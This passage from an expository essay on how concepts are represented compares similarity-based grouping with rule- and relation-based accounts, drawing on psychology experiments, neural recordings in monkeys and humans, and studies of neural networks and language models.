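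These results count against the simplest kind of similarity, distance from a centre. They count less against grouping, since a mixture model also records the spread of each group. Suppose quarters average 1 inch with a standard deviation of 0.05, and pizzas average 12 inches with a standard deviation of 3. The three-inch object is only 2 inches from the average quarter and 9 from the average pizza, but it is 40 standard deviations from the quarters and 3 from the pizzas. A mixture model with bell-shaped groups therefore classifies it as a pizza with near certainty. The model can do this from a good sample of coins, without a theory of them. The creature that changed shape is a better case for Murphy and Medin, because people seem to have given weight to where it came from, although the margin was small.

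The pizza result also holds only under narrow conditions. When Edward Smith and Steven Sloman tried to replicate it in 1994, they found the gap only when the procedure encouraged people to put a rule into words. People who chose without talking categorised in line with similarity. Hampton adds that the object had no property except its size, that nobody told the participants anything about the creature's organs or genes, and that the temperature task practically prompted them to reason about frequencies. All three tasks also depended on there being a correct answer, and a similarity theorist needn't accept that borderline cases have one.

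Hampton's own experiments show how strongly resemblance affects people's judgments even when it shouldn't. In one, participants were told about an animal whose parents were zebras but which looked and behaved just like a horse after an experimental diet. Only a third agreed that it was really a zebra. In other studies, people accepted that a blackboard is school furniture and that school furniture is furniture, but denied that a blackboard is furniture. This makes sense if they compared the items afresh each time using different features, but would be strange if they were applying a theory of furniture.

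He also reanalysed older data on ordinary categories, in which one group of people had rated how typical items were and another had decided whether they belonged. Typicality predicted membership almost perfectly for sports but much less consistently for fish, though some of the scatter for fish may have come from items that people barely knew. So the link between similarity and membership is strong in some everyday categories and weak in others, with no clear division between natural kinds and artefacts.

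Formal models based on similarity have also been hard to outperform. Nosofsky and Johansen, in *Exemplar-based accounts of "multiple-system" phenomena in perceptual categorization*, show that one model based on similarity to remembered examples can account for many results that others had taken as evidence for separate rules or prototypes. Robert Goldstone defended similarity in 1994, concluding that it is constrained enough to at least partly explain many categories.

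The two sides come closest to agreeing in Hampton's description of learning. People group things on the dimensions they have, then adjust the weights of those dimensions, and sometimes construct new ones, to get more useful categories. Similarity theorists can treat all of this as learning a better similarity space. Their critics reply that theory guides the search for that space.

### Chains, common marks and laws

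The points above concern which things get grouped together. Another argument is that a person can group the right things without having a concept of them.

The psychologist Lev Vygotsky reported the classic experiments in *Thought and Language* (1934). The experimenter showed a child 22 wooden blocks that varied in colour, shape, height and width. Each block had one of four nonsense words on its underside. "Lag" was on the tall, wide blocks, whatever their colour or shape. The experimenter turned over one block and asked the child to pick out the others with the same name. After each attempt, the experimenter revealed a mistake.

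Younger children often made what Vygotsky called complexes, groups whose members have real similarities but no single principle in common. A child might start from a yellow triangle, add more triangles until one happened to be blue, and then carry on with blue blocks of any shape. Goodman's discs have much the same structure. Vygotsky was especially interested in pseudo-concepts, in which a child given the yellow triangle collects all the triangles, as an adult with the concept of a triangle might, but does so by matching each block to the look of the sample. The child's pile is identical to the adult's, so one has to watch how the child handles further questions to find out how the child sorted the blocks.

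But the correct answer in this experiment was still a pair of visible features, height and width. Vasily Davydov, a later Soviet psychologist, instead distinguished empirical from theoretical generalisation. In empirical generalisation, people compare cases and keep what they have in common. In theoretical generalisation, they find a basic relation from which the cases arise and then derive the cases from it. A child who has compared plates, coins and wheels may recognise anything round. Someone who understands that a line segment turning about one fixed end traces a circle can also draw a circle of any size and see why every point on it is equally far from the centre.

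Davydov designed school mathematics around this distinction. Children learned number as a relation between a quantity and a unit, rather than by abstracting "three" from groups of three apples and three pencils. A dozen eggs is 12 if the unit is an egg and 2 if the unit is a box of six. Fractions follow from the same relation when the unit does not fit into the quantity a whole number of times.

In an older, philosophical version of this argument, Ernst Cassirer's *Substance and Function* (1910) holds that a concept is a rule that generates a series, not a list of features that its members share. For example, the numbers 3, 7, 11 and 15 are all odd, but so are 5 and 9. The rule "start at 3 and keep adding 4" excludes 5 and 9, determines the position of each member and produces the next one, 19.

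Cassirer also thought that the traditional account was wrong about what abstraction discards. If forming a general concept means dropping the details that differ, the most general concepts have the least in them. A mathematical formula works differently. The equation

$$\frac{x^2}{a^2} + \frac{y^2}{b^2} = 1$$

covers every ellipse centred on the origin and lined up with the axes, including circles, where *a* equals *b*. Nothing about a particular ellipse is lost for good, because one can recover it by filling in *a* and *b*. The formula replaces the details with variables. This is a real difference from k-means, where one cannot work backwards from a centre to the individual vegetables.

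### Otsuka's classification

In *What Machine Learning Tells Us About the Mathematical Structure of Concepts*, Otsuka (2024) uses Cassirer's idea and an earlier version of it by the philosopher Hermann Lotze to sort theories of concepts and the machine learning methods that resemble them.

| Approach | What a concept is | Mathematics | Example in computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstractionism | A set of defining features | Lattices | Knowledge bases of expert systems |
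| Similarity | A cluster of nearby points | Metric spaces | Word vectors |
| Functional | A law relating features to one another | Manifolds (curved surfaces of any dimension) | Variational autoencoders |
| Invariance | Rules for how a thing can change | Groups of transformations | Convolutional networks |

Lotze objected that abstracting from shared features permits absurd concepts. Cherries and raw meat are both red, juicy and edible, but "red juicy food" is a poor concept. He proposed writing a concept as *S* = *F*(*a*, *b*, *c*) rather than *S* = *a* + *b* + *c*, because its features constrain one another. For example, how an animal breathes has to suit how it moves. Otsuka extends the objection to clusters. One can merge any regions of a similarity space, including the separate patches that make up grue, so something has to limit which shapes count as concepts.

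A function can determine which things belong together. To define healthy food, one can map each food to its calories, fibre and protein, mark off a region of good values, and count every food that falls in that region as healthy. Kale and lentils then belong together because of a relation that also applies to foods nobody has yet considered. Constraints can also change the distances between things. If people's weights depended strictly on their heights, everyone would lie on a single curve in the plane of height and weight. Two points could be close in the plane but far apart along the curve, and one body could gradually change into the other only by moving along the curve.

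Variational autoencoders learn something like this from data. They compress each image to a point in a space, add a little random noise, and learn to reconstruct the image, so that neighbouring points represent similar images. After training on faces, moving along a path from one point to another can gradually turn a face with glasses into one without. This suggests that the space reflects how faces can vary. It doesn't show that the network has found a law in Cassirer's sense, because Otsuka notes that not every smooth surface of this kind is the set of solutions to a suitable smooth equation.

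The invariance approach adds what happens when a thing changes. Let *g* be a change, such as turning a head, and φ the map from images to representations. If φ(*g*(*x*)) = φ(*x*), the representation ignores the change, which is useful for recognising whose face it is. If instead

$$\varphi(g(x)) = \psi(g)(\varphi(x)),$$

then the change in the image corresponds to a change ψ(*g*) in the representation, which is useful for telling which way the face is pointing. A plain grouping of faces by person keeps only the part that stays the same.

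Otsuka associates the lattice and similarity approaches mainly with description, and the functional and invariance approaches mainly with inference. This doesn't clearly support the view that grouping is a lower stage, because Otsuka also warns that no kind of model is tied to one role, and points out that language researchers regularly use similarity spaces for prediction.

### When a system learns its own features

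Neural networks remove the similarity view's most obvious weakness, that a theorist had to pick the features. A simple word-embedding program can start with a vocabulary of 10,000 words, each as a separate unit, and reduce it to a few hundred dimensions that nobody specified. Rogers and McClelland's network likewise came to rely on wings more than on yellowness without anyone setting the weights by hand.

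The ugly duckling theorem still applies, but the choice of feature weights now happens earlier. In contrastive learning, which Otsuka describes, a network gets pairs of examples marked as similar or dissimilar, and learns to put similar examples close together and dissimilar ones far apart. Whoever decides how to make the pairs chooses those weights. Other training tasks do the same less directly. A network trained to predict an aircraft's take-off weight from pictures of Goodman's luggage would group the bags as the pilot does, and one trained to predict where each bag was going would group them as the owners do. Which grouping is more correct depends on what it is for.

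Learned features can also differ from the ones people would have chosen. Adversarial examples are images that a network misclassifies after changes too small for people to notice. Otsuka cites work that traces them to complex features that predict the right answer but do not match anything people perceive.

The grue problem is harder to solve. If two features agree on every training example, the examples give no evidence for one over the other, however many there are. How a network treats the first case where they differ depends on its design, its training procedure and what it learned earlier, including any learned bias toward some hypotheses over others. More varied data reduces the problem in practice because fewer features agree on every example, but the problem returns when new cases vary in a way the training data didn't.

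Murphy and Medin's argument is somewhat weaker because the network gave more weight to wings based on correlations in its data, without an explicit theory. The guest in the swimming pool is harder to account for this way, since the conclusion seems to depend on an explanation. But a system that had read enough stories about parties could have learned that connection too, so one would need a less familiar example to distinguish the two accounts.

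Learning better features does least to answer Cassirer and Davydov, because their objection was not about which features people had chosen. A network could put every circle in one group and everything else in another, and this grouping would still not provide a way to draw another circle. An autoencoder trained on the same pictures might well be able to draw one. It would then have learned more than the grouping, whether or not anyone could find the equation of a circle inside it.

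## Representing a distinction so that it carries over to new cases

Someone who understands thermostats can tell whether a room is at its set temperature or needs correcting. If they also have the concept of negative feedback, they can make the same distinction for a central bank, based on whether inflation is at its goal. A system could put both cases of "needs correcting" in one group and still be unable to carry the distinction from thermostats to central banks, if it had stored the cases as two unrelated facts. Whether the distinction carries over depends on how the system arranges its representations, and neuroscientists can measure that arrangement.

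### Testing a classifier on conditions it has not seen

A linear classifier multiplies each number in a vector by a weight, adds up the results, and gives one answer if the total is above a threshold and another if below. In two dimensions, this draws a straight line between two sets of points. Researchers often train such a classifier on recordings from a brain area to find out what information the area carries. They usually test it on new recordings of the same conditions, so the classifier can do well by learning each condition separately.

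In *The geometry of abstraction in hippocampus and prefrontal cortex*, Bernardi, Benna and colleagues (2020) instead held back whole conditions from training. For the thermostat and the bank, this would mean training the classifier only on rooms and testing it only on inflation. They call the resulting accuracy cross-condition generalisation performance. They define a variable as abstract if this accuracy differs significantly from the accuracy expected with the conditions at random positions.

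### Four points on a plane

Let context A be the thermostat and context B the bank, and let the value be 0 if the quantity is at its goal and 1 if it needs correcting. Suppose a system represents each of the four cases by two numbers, with A0 at (0, 0) and A1 at (1, 0). A classifier trained only on A0 and A1 learns to answer "needs correcting" whenever the first number is above one half. How well this rule works for the bank depends on where the system puts B0 and B1.

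| Layout | B0 | B1 | Accuracy in B of the rule learned in A | Can a straight line separate A from B? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square | (0, 1) | (1, 1) | 100% | Yes |
| Swapped | (1, 1) | (0, 1) | 0% | Yes |
| Collapsed | (0, 0) | (1, 0) | 100% | No |
| Shifted | (2, 1) | (3, 1) | 50% | Yes |

In every row, the correct grouping puts A0 with B0 and A1 with B1. A list of groups alone would therefore be the same for all four layouts, even though the rule is always right in two of them and always wrong in another. This supports part (a) of premise 2, that a record of which cases go together does not by itself extend to new cases.

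In the swapped layout, even a classifier trained on all four points would fail, because the two pairs have the same midpoint, (½, ½), and no straight line can separate them. The collapsed layout carries the distinction over perfectly, but it removes the difference between a cold room and inflation, which a system would need to decide whether to turn on the heating.

The collapsed layout consists of two clusters, so it also supports the opposing view. Bernardi and colleagues call this kind of layout, with the clusters formed by context, "abstraction by clustering". By their measure, grouping is enough for one distinction to carry over, as long as the system puts the members of a group close together. The square also keeps a second distinction, and each distinction carries over when the other changes.

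One can compare layouts without training a classifier, by checking whether the step from 0 to 1 points the same way in both contexts. The cosine of the angle between the two steps is

$$\cos\theta = \frac{(A_1 - A_0)\cdot(B_1 - B_0)}{\lVert A_1 - A_0\rVert \, \lVert B_1 - B_0\rVert}.$$

The cosine is 1 for the square and −1 for the swapped layout. With more conditions, Bernardi and colleagues average the cosines over all pairs of steps, using the matching of conditions that gives the highest average, which they call the parallelism score. They warn that a high score doesn't guarantee that the distinction carries over. In the shifted layout, for example, the cosine is also 1, but both bank cases lie above the threshold learned from rooms, so the classifier always labels inflation as needing correction.

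A system could also give each case its own dimension, with A0 at (1, 0, 0, 0), A1 at (0, 1, 0, 0) and so on. The steps are then at right angles, so their cosine is 0. A classifier trained on the rooms subtracts the first number from the second. This gives 0 for both bank cases, so its accuracy on them is at chance. Random patterns across many neurons give nearly the same result.

An advantage of this arrangement is that a linear classifier trained on all four cases can separate any two of them from the other two. On the square, it cannot separate A0 and B1 from A1 and B0, because these pairs again share a midpoint. A system needs this split if the right response to a value reverses with the context.

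However, lifting B1 half a unit out of the plane, to (1, 1, ½), offers a compromise. A flat surface can then separate any two of the points from the others, and the rules for value and context still carry over in both directions. In simulations, Bernardi and colleagues found that a surprisingly wide range of distortions had both advantages.

### Monkeys and an unannounced switch

Bernardi and colleagues tested two macaques with four familiar images. For two of the images, the monkey had to release a button, and for the other two it had to keep holding it. Correct responses to two of the images earned a reward. After 50 to 70 trials, all four correct responses reversed without warning. The two sets of rules were the contexts, and in the trials they analysed, nothing on the screen showed which set was in force.

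After the rules switched, the monkeys almost always got the first image wrong. They then did better than chance on the other images, which they had not yet seen under the new rules. Trials in the same context have in common only that they tend to occur close together in time, so context here is a fairly pure example of a latent relationship.

The researchers recorded from 1,378 neurons in the hippocampus and two parts of the prefrontal cortex, the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex and the anterior cingulate cortex. Four images in two contexts make eight conditions, and there are 35 ways to divide these into two sets of four. Just before an image appeared, ordinary classifiers could recover most of these divisions, but few divisions carried over to conditions left out of training. The divisions by context and by whether the previous trial had brought a reward carried over in all three areas.

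Shortly after the image appeared, a classifier could still read context from the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex with about 90 percent accuracy, but generalisation across conditions was at chance, so the information was present in a form that didn't carry over. Bernardi and colleagues suspect that the animal was combining the image with the context to choose a response. That would make sense, since the response to each image reversed with the context, and a square layout does not support splitting the image-context combinations by response.

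The layout also had some connection with behaviour, since cross-condition generalisation for context fell by about 0.11 in the hippocampus and 0.07 in each prefrontal area when the monkeys made mistakes. Ordinary decoding did not fall significantly. But the researchers point out that a monkey could make the same inferences by memorising a large table of possible trial sequences, without representing context at all. The monkeys had also seen all the left-out conditions many times, so these were new only to the classifier.

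The researchers also trained a small network to report whether handwritten digits from 1 to 8 were odd or even and whether they were above 4. A classifier trained on the network's last hidden layer could recover all 35 ways of dividing the digits into two groups of four almost perfectly. But only the two divisions that the network had learned to report carried over to digits left out of the classifier's training. A classifier's ability to recover a distinction is therefore weak evidence that the network represents it in a reusable way.

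### How the layout changes with learning

Macaques in such experiments have already been trained for a long time, so the recordings can't show how the layout arose. Wójcik, Stroud and colleagues (2026), in *Learning shapes neural geometry in the primate prefrontal cortex*, started recording on the first day that two macaques were exposed to a new rule. The animals saw a colour and then a shape. Blue with a square and green with a diamond brought a reward, and the other two combinations did not, so neither colour nor shape alone predicted the reward.

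At first, a classifier could read colour, shape and their rewarded combination from the activity of the 376 prefrontal neurons. During training, colour and shape became harder to read, as did the shape's width, which never mattered, but the combination stayed as readable as before. When the researchers then introduced new stimuli under the same rule, the activity reorganised so that old and new cases lay along a shared axis.

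This partly answers the worry about familiar conditions, because the stimuli were new to the animals as well as to the classifier. But the layout kept changing after the new stimuli appeared, so at least part of the shared axis came from learning to connect the two sets, rather than from the representation of the first set alone.

In 2024, Hristos Courellis, Juri Minxha and colleagues published a similar experiment with people. According to *The shape of our thoughts*, the team's own account, 17 epilepsy patients with electrodes in their brains learned to answer "left" or "right" to images, with the correct answers depending on a hidden context. The researchers recorded from more than 3,000 neurons in six brain areas. The hippocampus represented context in a form that carried over between conditions only when patients inferred the new answers after the context switched.

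Stefano Fusi, who worked on both this study and the one with monkeys, gives an everyday example in *Scientists Capture Clearest Glimpse of How Brain Cells Embody Thought*, from Columbia's Zuckerman Institute. Someone who lives in both New York and London looks right before crossing a road in Britain, even in a Welsh village they have never visited. They don't have to relearn which way to look on each road, because knowing they are in Britain is enough.

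People reached the same kind of layout whether they had worked out the rules by trial and error or the researchers had told them. This is hard to explain if the layout comes only from gradual exposure to many examples. In people, the effect appeared only in the hippocampus, but the monkey study also found it in the prefrontal cortex.

### A swapped layout in the brain

*Neural geometry in the human hippocampus enables generalization across spatial position* (Chericoni, Diao and colleagues, 2026) describes what seems to be a real case of the swapped layout. The researchers recorded from 726 hippocampal neurons while 21 patients played a video game in which they steered an avatar after fleeing prey. Many rounds had two prey, and the player could chase either. The researchers trained a classifier to tell from neural activity whether the player's avatar was on the left or right of the screen,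 then applied it to activity related to the positions of the prey.

It was right 73 percent of the time for the prey the player caught and 32 percent of the time for the prey the player ignored. Random guessing would give 50 percent, and reversing every answer for the ignored prey would raise 32 percent to 68 percent, so the map for that prey was roughly a mirror image of the player's own.

Chericoni and colleagues count both results as generalisation. This fits the definition, since 32 percent also differs significantly from chance, but it seems too generous. A part of the brain that applied one rule to both prey would usually be wrong about the ignored one, and it would need information about which prey it was reading to correct the error. The two maps are clearly related, but using that relation takes an additional step that isn't part of the original distinction.

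The brain can also represent different distinctions with different neurons. *Distinct neuronal populations in the human brain combine content and context* reports that largely separate populations represented pictures and the questions people were answering about them. The representation of pictures generalised across questions, and the representation of questions generalised across pictures. Only 50 neurons represented specific combinations of picture and question. This is the square layout with its sides aligned with individual neurons, whereas in the monkeys most neurons responded to a mixture of variables.

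### The same task for language models

In *Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models*, Zeng and Wang (2026) turned the reversal task into text. The stimuli were nonsense words such as "baf" and "teq", the answers were "left" and "right", and a correct answer earned $5 or $25. Before each choice, the model received the whole history of words, answers and rewards. As in the other experiments, all the correct answers switched at once, without notice.

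A session counted as showing inference if accuracy on the trial after the first error was better than chance. Fewer of the models' sessions than people's met this standard, although larger open models met it more often than small ones. In the sessions that did, people were right more than 90 percent of the time on that trial and the models about 80 percent. Some of this similarity is guaranteed, because the researchers selected the sessions by their accuracy on that very trial. (The models also all date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may well do better.)

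When a model made the inference, its middle and upper layers represented context in a layout like the one in the human hippocampus. Zeng and Wang then added a term to the training objective that favoured this layout in the higher layers, and inference became 2.7 times as common. The brain recordings show only that the layout and the inference occur together. The training experiment gives some reason to think that the layout helps to produce the inference, though the added term may have had other effects too.

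### Matching by role

In all these experiments, the cases shared a variable that a classifier could decode, such as context or position. The thermostat and the bank also share a pattern of interactions. In 1983 the psychologist Dedre Gentner proposed structure mapping, an account of how people use such patterns.

On this account, a person represents each situation as objects, their attributes and the relations between them. An attribute describes a single object, such as a thermostat being white, while a relation connects two or more, such as the heating warming the room. To draw an analogy, the person then pairs objects in one situation with objects in the other so that as many relations as possible hold in both, and ignores most of the attributes.

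| Role | Thermostat | Central bank |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity to control | Room temperature | Inflation |
| Goal | The setting | The inflation target |
| Correction | Turning on the heating | Raising interest rates |

According to Gentner's systematicity principle, a shared relation counts for more when it belongs to a connected system, especially one linked by relations between relations, such as causation. The feedback loop is worth matching because the deviation and the correction each affect the other. The thermostat is also smaller than the room, and the bank smaller than the economy, but little else depends on that shared relation.

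Gentner's scheme also includes abstraction. An ordinary analogy, such as the one between the solar system and an atom, compares two concrete things. In what Gentner called an abstraction, one side consists almost entirely of relations, as when we say that the atom is a central force system. Calling a thermostat a case of negative feedback is another example.

This explains what carries over, a set of roles and the relations between them, but not where the roles come from. In computer models of structure mapping, a programmer traditionally divided the input descriptions into objects, attributes and relations beforehand. In 1992 David Chalmers, Robert French and Douglas Hofstadter objected that finding an analogy consists mostly of choosing the right description. Choosing features for a measure of similarity poses the same difficulty.

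Some evidence suggests that the brain represents positions in a structure separately from the items that occupy them. *An abstract relational map emerges in the human medial prefrontal cortex* describes an experiment in which people learned objects arranged on two networks. When an object from one network followed an object from the other, the response in the medial prefrontal cortex depended on how far apart their positions were, as if both objects were on a single map. In *Flexible neural representations of abstract structural knowledge in the human entorhinal cortex*, Mark, Schwartenbeck and colleagues (2026) start from their earlier finding that people can transfer knowledge between tasks that share only the statistical rules linking one state to the next.

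### Passing on only the comparisons

A neural network could learn to use roles if it never saw anything else. Webb, Frankland and colleagues (2023), in *The Relational Bottleneck as an Inductive Bias for Efficient Abstraction*, describe networks designed in this way. A relational bottleneck is any mechanism that lets information about relations between objects through to the later stages of a system and blocks information about the objects themselves. If the objects are $x_1, \ldots, x_N$, the later stages receive only

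$$R = \{ r(x_i, x_j) \}_{i \neq j},$$

where $r$ compares two objects. A common choice for $r$ is the inner product, which multiplies two vectors number by number and adds up the results.

Take a dog, a cat and the same dog again, followed by a plane, a car and the same plane. Suppose that every vector has length 1 and that different objects have vectors at right angles. The inner product is then 1 for a repeated object and 0 otherwise. Including the comparison of each object with itself, both sequences give the same table:

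$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 1 \\ 0 & 1 & 0 \\ 1 & 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

A network that has learned to recognise this table for animals will recognise it for vehicles without further training, because it cannot learn to associate the pattern with dogs.

The Emergent Symbol Binding Network makes a similar comparison, one object at a time. It stores a vector for each object's appearance, paired with a vector from a separate part of the network, the controller. When another object arrives, the network compares its appearance with the stored ones and returns the controller vectors paired with the closest matches. Because the controller never receives the objects' appearance, it has to use the same vector for "the item that came first" whether that item was a dog or a plane. Webb and colleagues consider these controller vectors a kind of learned symbol.

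In one test, researchers trained several networks on simple patterns of identity among 100 objects. Most of the networks did well when all 100 objects appeared in training. When training used five objects and the test used the other 95, only the Emergent Symbol Binding Network still generalised well. It could learn such patterns from as few as four examples. Networks that had a similar memory but didn't separate an object's appearance from its role in the pattern needed about ten times as much data and didn't generalise as well.

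The same network also learned to count somewhat as children do. When trained to hand over a requested number of objects, it learned one through four gradually, then learned the higher numbers quickly after reaching five. A Transformer, the design behind most language models, took about as long to learn each new number as the one before. The bottleneck had allowed the controller to learn the general procedure of stopping when the count matched the request.

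A perfect bottleneck treats dogs and planes alike, so it fails at any task where the difference matters, and Webb and colleagues accept that human reasoning mixes abstract structure with concrete content. The simplest versions of the design compare objects along only one dimension. An ordinary inner product is symmetric, so it can't distinguish "A is larger than B" from "B is larger than A". A network called the Abstractor avoids this problem by encoding the two sides of each comparison differently.

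The table above also depended on vectors at right angles. In a real network, a dog and a cat might score 0.6 and a plane and a car 0.2, and the later stages would have to determine which scores count as "same". So the bottleneck still needs a good similarity space. Webb and colleagues think the bottleneck may lead networks to learn something like Gentner's mapping, but they leave the connection to future work.

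### Training examples that require the relation

There are alternatives to changing the design. In 2019 Felix Hill and colleagues trained networks on visual analogies, in which the network had to continue the relation from one row of pictures in another row. For instance, if the shapes in the first row increased in number, the shapes in the second row might have to get darker.

If only one answer option continues the second row sensibly, a network can pick it without using the first row. Hill and colleagues therefore chose wrong options that also completed some relation in the second row, just not the relation in the first, so that a network had to compare the two rows to answer correctly. With this training, even simple networks became much better at applying relations to new kinds of features, and they concluded that the choice of training examples mattered more than an elaborate network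 design.

In *A Relational Inductive Bias for Dimensional Abstraction in Neural Networks*, Campbell and Cohen (2024) trained a network to judge how similar two pictures were by directly computing the distance between its representations of them. The pictures varied in size and brightness. The network learned a separate direction for each property and generalised to values outside the training range sooner than a standard network did.

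They then used four-sided shapes, ranging from regular to irregular, to compare the relational network with one trained by a standard contrastive method. The standard network separated the kinds of shape better. A classifier could identify the kind from its representations 92 percent of the time, against 86 percent for the relational network. But the relational network better represented how regular a shape was, accounting for 89 percent of the variation, compared with 68 percent for the standard network.

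The network with the cleaner groups had a poorer representation of the quality that ran across those groups. This is a good example of the difference between sorting cases and representing a dimension on which they vary. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the bottleneck, because the two networks also differed in their training.

In *Unraveling the Geometry of Visual Relational Reasoning*, Shang, Kreiman and Sompolinsky (2025) report a result more favourable to grouping. They trained four kinds of network to classify rows of pictures by 35 rules, such as "the number of objects stays constant". They then showed each network a row that followed one of five rules left out of training, along with two other rows, and counted the closer of the two as the network's answer. The task was therefore to group rows by distance when the relation was new to the network.

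The best network was wrong on 26.8 percent of the questions, and 25 people who answered the same questions were wrong on 27.0 percent. This network applied the same relation module to every feature, so its design favored treating "constant number" and "constant shape" alike. Many of the same rules were hard for both the network and people. But the networks were trained on 400,000 rows, while people had no training on the rules. Many of the new rules also combined familiar parts, so a network might have been trained on "constant number" and some other rule about shape before it was tested on "constant shape".

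Shang and colleagues could predict these errors from the geometry. The representations of all rows that follow one rule form a cloud, and errors become rarer as the clouds move apart relative to their spread. Scatter along the line between two clouds causes more errors than scatter across it. They combine these quantities into a signal-to-noise ratio and calculate the error rate as the chance that a random value from a standard bell curve exceeds that ratio. A ratio of 0 gives an error rate of 50 percent, and a ratio of about 0.6 gives 27 percent, the best network's error rate. Grouping can evidently carry over to a new relation once training has produced a suitable space.

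### Symbol-like mechanisms in ordinary networks

Neural networks can learn some relations without a special design. In the hierarchical equality task, a network sees two pairs of objects and must report whether the pairs match, meaning that both are "same" or both are "different". Two apples match two cups because both pairs are "same", and an apple and a cup match a shoe and a hat because both pairs are "different". *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) describes work from 2023 in which networks with standard training applied this relation to new objects, as long as the inputs were distributed, meaning that each object was a pattern over many shared units.

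That condition makes sense because, if each object has its own input unit, training never adjusts the connections from a new object's unit, and the network has learned nothing it can apply to that object. If objects share units, a new object activates them in a new pattern, but the network has already learned to use their connections. The layout with four separate dimensions differs from the square in the same way.

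Language models face a related problem when they have to keep track of who has what, as in a text that says Ann has the key and Bob has the map. Jiahai Feng and Jacob Steinhardt found in 2024 that models add a kind of tag to the representations of a person and an object that belong together. When the researchers swapped the tags, the models' answers changed accordingly. The tag doesn't depend on the name "Ann" or on keys, so it works rather like a variable.

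In 2025, Yukang Yang, Taylor Webb and colleagues found a fuller version of this in models continuing patterns such as ABA with arbitrary words. Parts of the early layers turned each word into a code for its role in the pattern. Later parts predicted which role came next, and others then retrieved the word that filled that role. This process resembles the Emergent Symbol Binding Network, even though nobody had built a bottleneck into these models.

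Findings of this kind can be overinterpreted. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* notes that much research on language models assumes a linear readout can recover abstract variables, for tasks from arithmetic to judging whether a statement is true. But in both the monkeys' prefrontal cortex and the digit network, a classifier could read a variable accurately even when the representation did not generalise to conditions left out of training. Exchanging tags is a stronger test because it changes what the model does.

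## Extrapolating beyond the range of the examples

In most experiments on transfer between contexts, the new cases combined familiar values in new ways. Extrapolation is harder because the new values lie outside the range of the examples, as with a heating forecast for a day colder than any on record. Stored cases and averages are poor guides to such values, but a rule may still apply.

### An equation for feedback

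Take a heating system that corrects the temperature in proportion to the error, meaning the difference between the room's temperature and the target. A room at 10 degrees with a target of 20 has an error of −10. In each round, the system changes the temperature by *k* times the error, in the opposite direction, where *k* is the strength of the correction. The next error is therefore

$$e_{t+1} = e_t - k e_t = (1-k)\,e_t.$$

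| Strength *k* | Error at the start | After one round | After two rounds | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −10 | −5 | −2.5 | Settles smoothly |
| 1.5 | −10 | +5 | −2.5 | Overshoots, then settles |
| 2.5 | −10 | +15 | −22.5 | Overshoots further each time |

If *k* is 1, the first correction removes the whole error. If *k* is 2, the room swings between 10 and 30 degrees forever.

Suppose a learner has seen many such systems, all with *k* between 0 and 1, and predicts the next error by averaging the most similar cases. For a starting error of −10, every stored answer lies between −10 and 0, so any average of them must too. When *k* is 2.5, the nearest stored cases have *k* just below 1, so the learner predicts an almost perfect correction. More cases of the same kind would not help. A learner who has the equation can put in 2.5 and work out that the swings will grow.

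Whether a case is outside the range also depends on what the learner records. If it stores the ratio of each error to the one before, every case with a *k* of 0.5 has a ratio of 0.5, whether the error was −1 or −10. The learner can then handle an error of −100, even though it has never seen one. It still fails when *k* is 1.5, because all its stored ratios lie between 0 and 1 and the correct ratio is −0.5.

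### People who learn a curve

Psychologists study extrapolation with function-learning tasks, in which people learn to predict one quantity from another. Only three studies had tested how people extrapolate in these tasks before *Extrapolation* (DeLosh, Busemeyer and McDaniel, 1997). In that study, 108 students learned to predict how much arousal a dose of an unknown substance would cause. One bar on the screen showed the dose, from 0 to 100. The student filled in a second bar, from 0 to 250, to predict the arousal, and then saw the correct answer. All 200 training trials used doses between 30 and 70. The students then made 45 predictions without feedback, a third for doses below 30 and a third for doses above 70.

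Each student learned a straight line, an exponential curve or the quadratic curve

$$y = 210 - \frac{(x-50)^2}{12},$$

which peaks at a dose of 50 and falls away on both sides. Students who learned the quadratic saw only answers between about 177 and 210. For a dose of 99, the correct answer is about 10.

Within the training range, predictions for new doses were off by only 3.2 units on average, compared with 2.4 at the end of training. Outside it, people's predictions went far beyond the answers they had learned, and in the right direction, but were consistently too low for the straight line and too high for both curves. Of the 36 people who learned the quadratic, 29 extrapolated at both ends, five only at the low end and two at neither. The 29 averaged 63 at the low extreme and 81 at the high one, though a few followed the curve very closely.

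DeLosh and colleagues then compared four models, which they fitted only to the training trials. The associative-learning model links each dose to the answers that followed it and applies what it learns about one dose to similar doses. Its answers barely left the trained range, even when it generalized far more broadly than the training data supported. A rule-based model that fits a polynomial extended the line and the quadratic perfectly, unlike people. Another rule-based model, which used logarithms, made errors, but often in the wrong direction.

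The best match was a hybrid, the extrapolation-association model (EXAM). It learns links between doses and answers like the associative model, but when a new dose *x* arrives, it finds the closest stored dose $x_i$, recalls its answer $y_i$ and continues in a straight line:

$$y = y_i + \frac{y_{i+1} - y_{i-1}}{x_{i+1} - x_{i-1}}\,(x - x_i).$$

At the edge of the range, where there is no next dose, EXAM takes the slope from the last two doses. For example, some students trained on eight doses, the highest being 64 and 69.5. The correct answers for these two on the quadratic are 193.7 and 178.3, so the slope is about −2.8. With perfect memory of the training cases, EXAM would predict about 96 for a dose of 99, which is much closer to the 81 that people gave than to the correct 10.

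EXAM stores individual cases rather than a rule for the whole curve, and it extrapolates well outside their range using one general procedure for continuing a slope. DeLosh and colleagues therefore reverse the usual order, in which abstraction comes before extrapolation. Their subtitle calls extrapolation the "sine qua non" for abstraction because their model abstracts only when it has to respond to a new case. They also point out that a model that learned the slopes during training would make nearly the same predictions, so the results don't show when people abstracted.

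In a second experiment, DeLosh and colleagues told 24 people to memorise individual pairs from a quadratic, without mentioning any relationship between them. These people extrapolated in almost the same way, so the effect doesn't depend on telling people to look for a function.

### Exemplar learners and rule learners

*Individual differences in learning and transfer* (2014) distinguishes exemplar learners, who focus on memorising the training cases, from rule learners, who try to find the regularity behind them. The two groups do about equally well on familiar cases but differ when they have to extrapolate.

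*Evidence for rule versus exemplar learning strategies as stable individual differences* (Herzog and Goldwater, 2025) used the same kind of task. Participants imagined studying an organism from Mars that absorbs one invented element, Zebon, and releases another, Beros. The relationship was V-shaped, with the amount of Beros falling as Zebon rose to 100 and increasing as Zebon rose further. Zebon stayed between 80 and 120 in training but ranged from 50 to 150 in the test.

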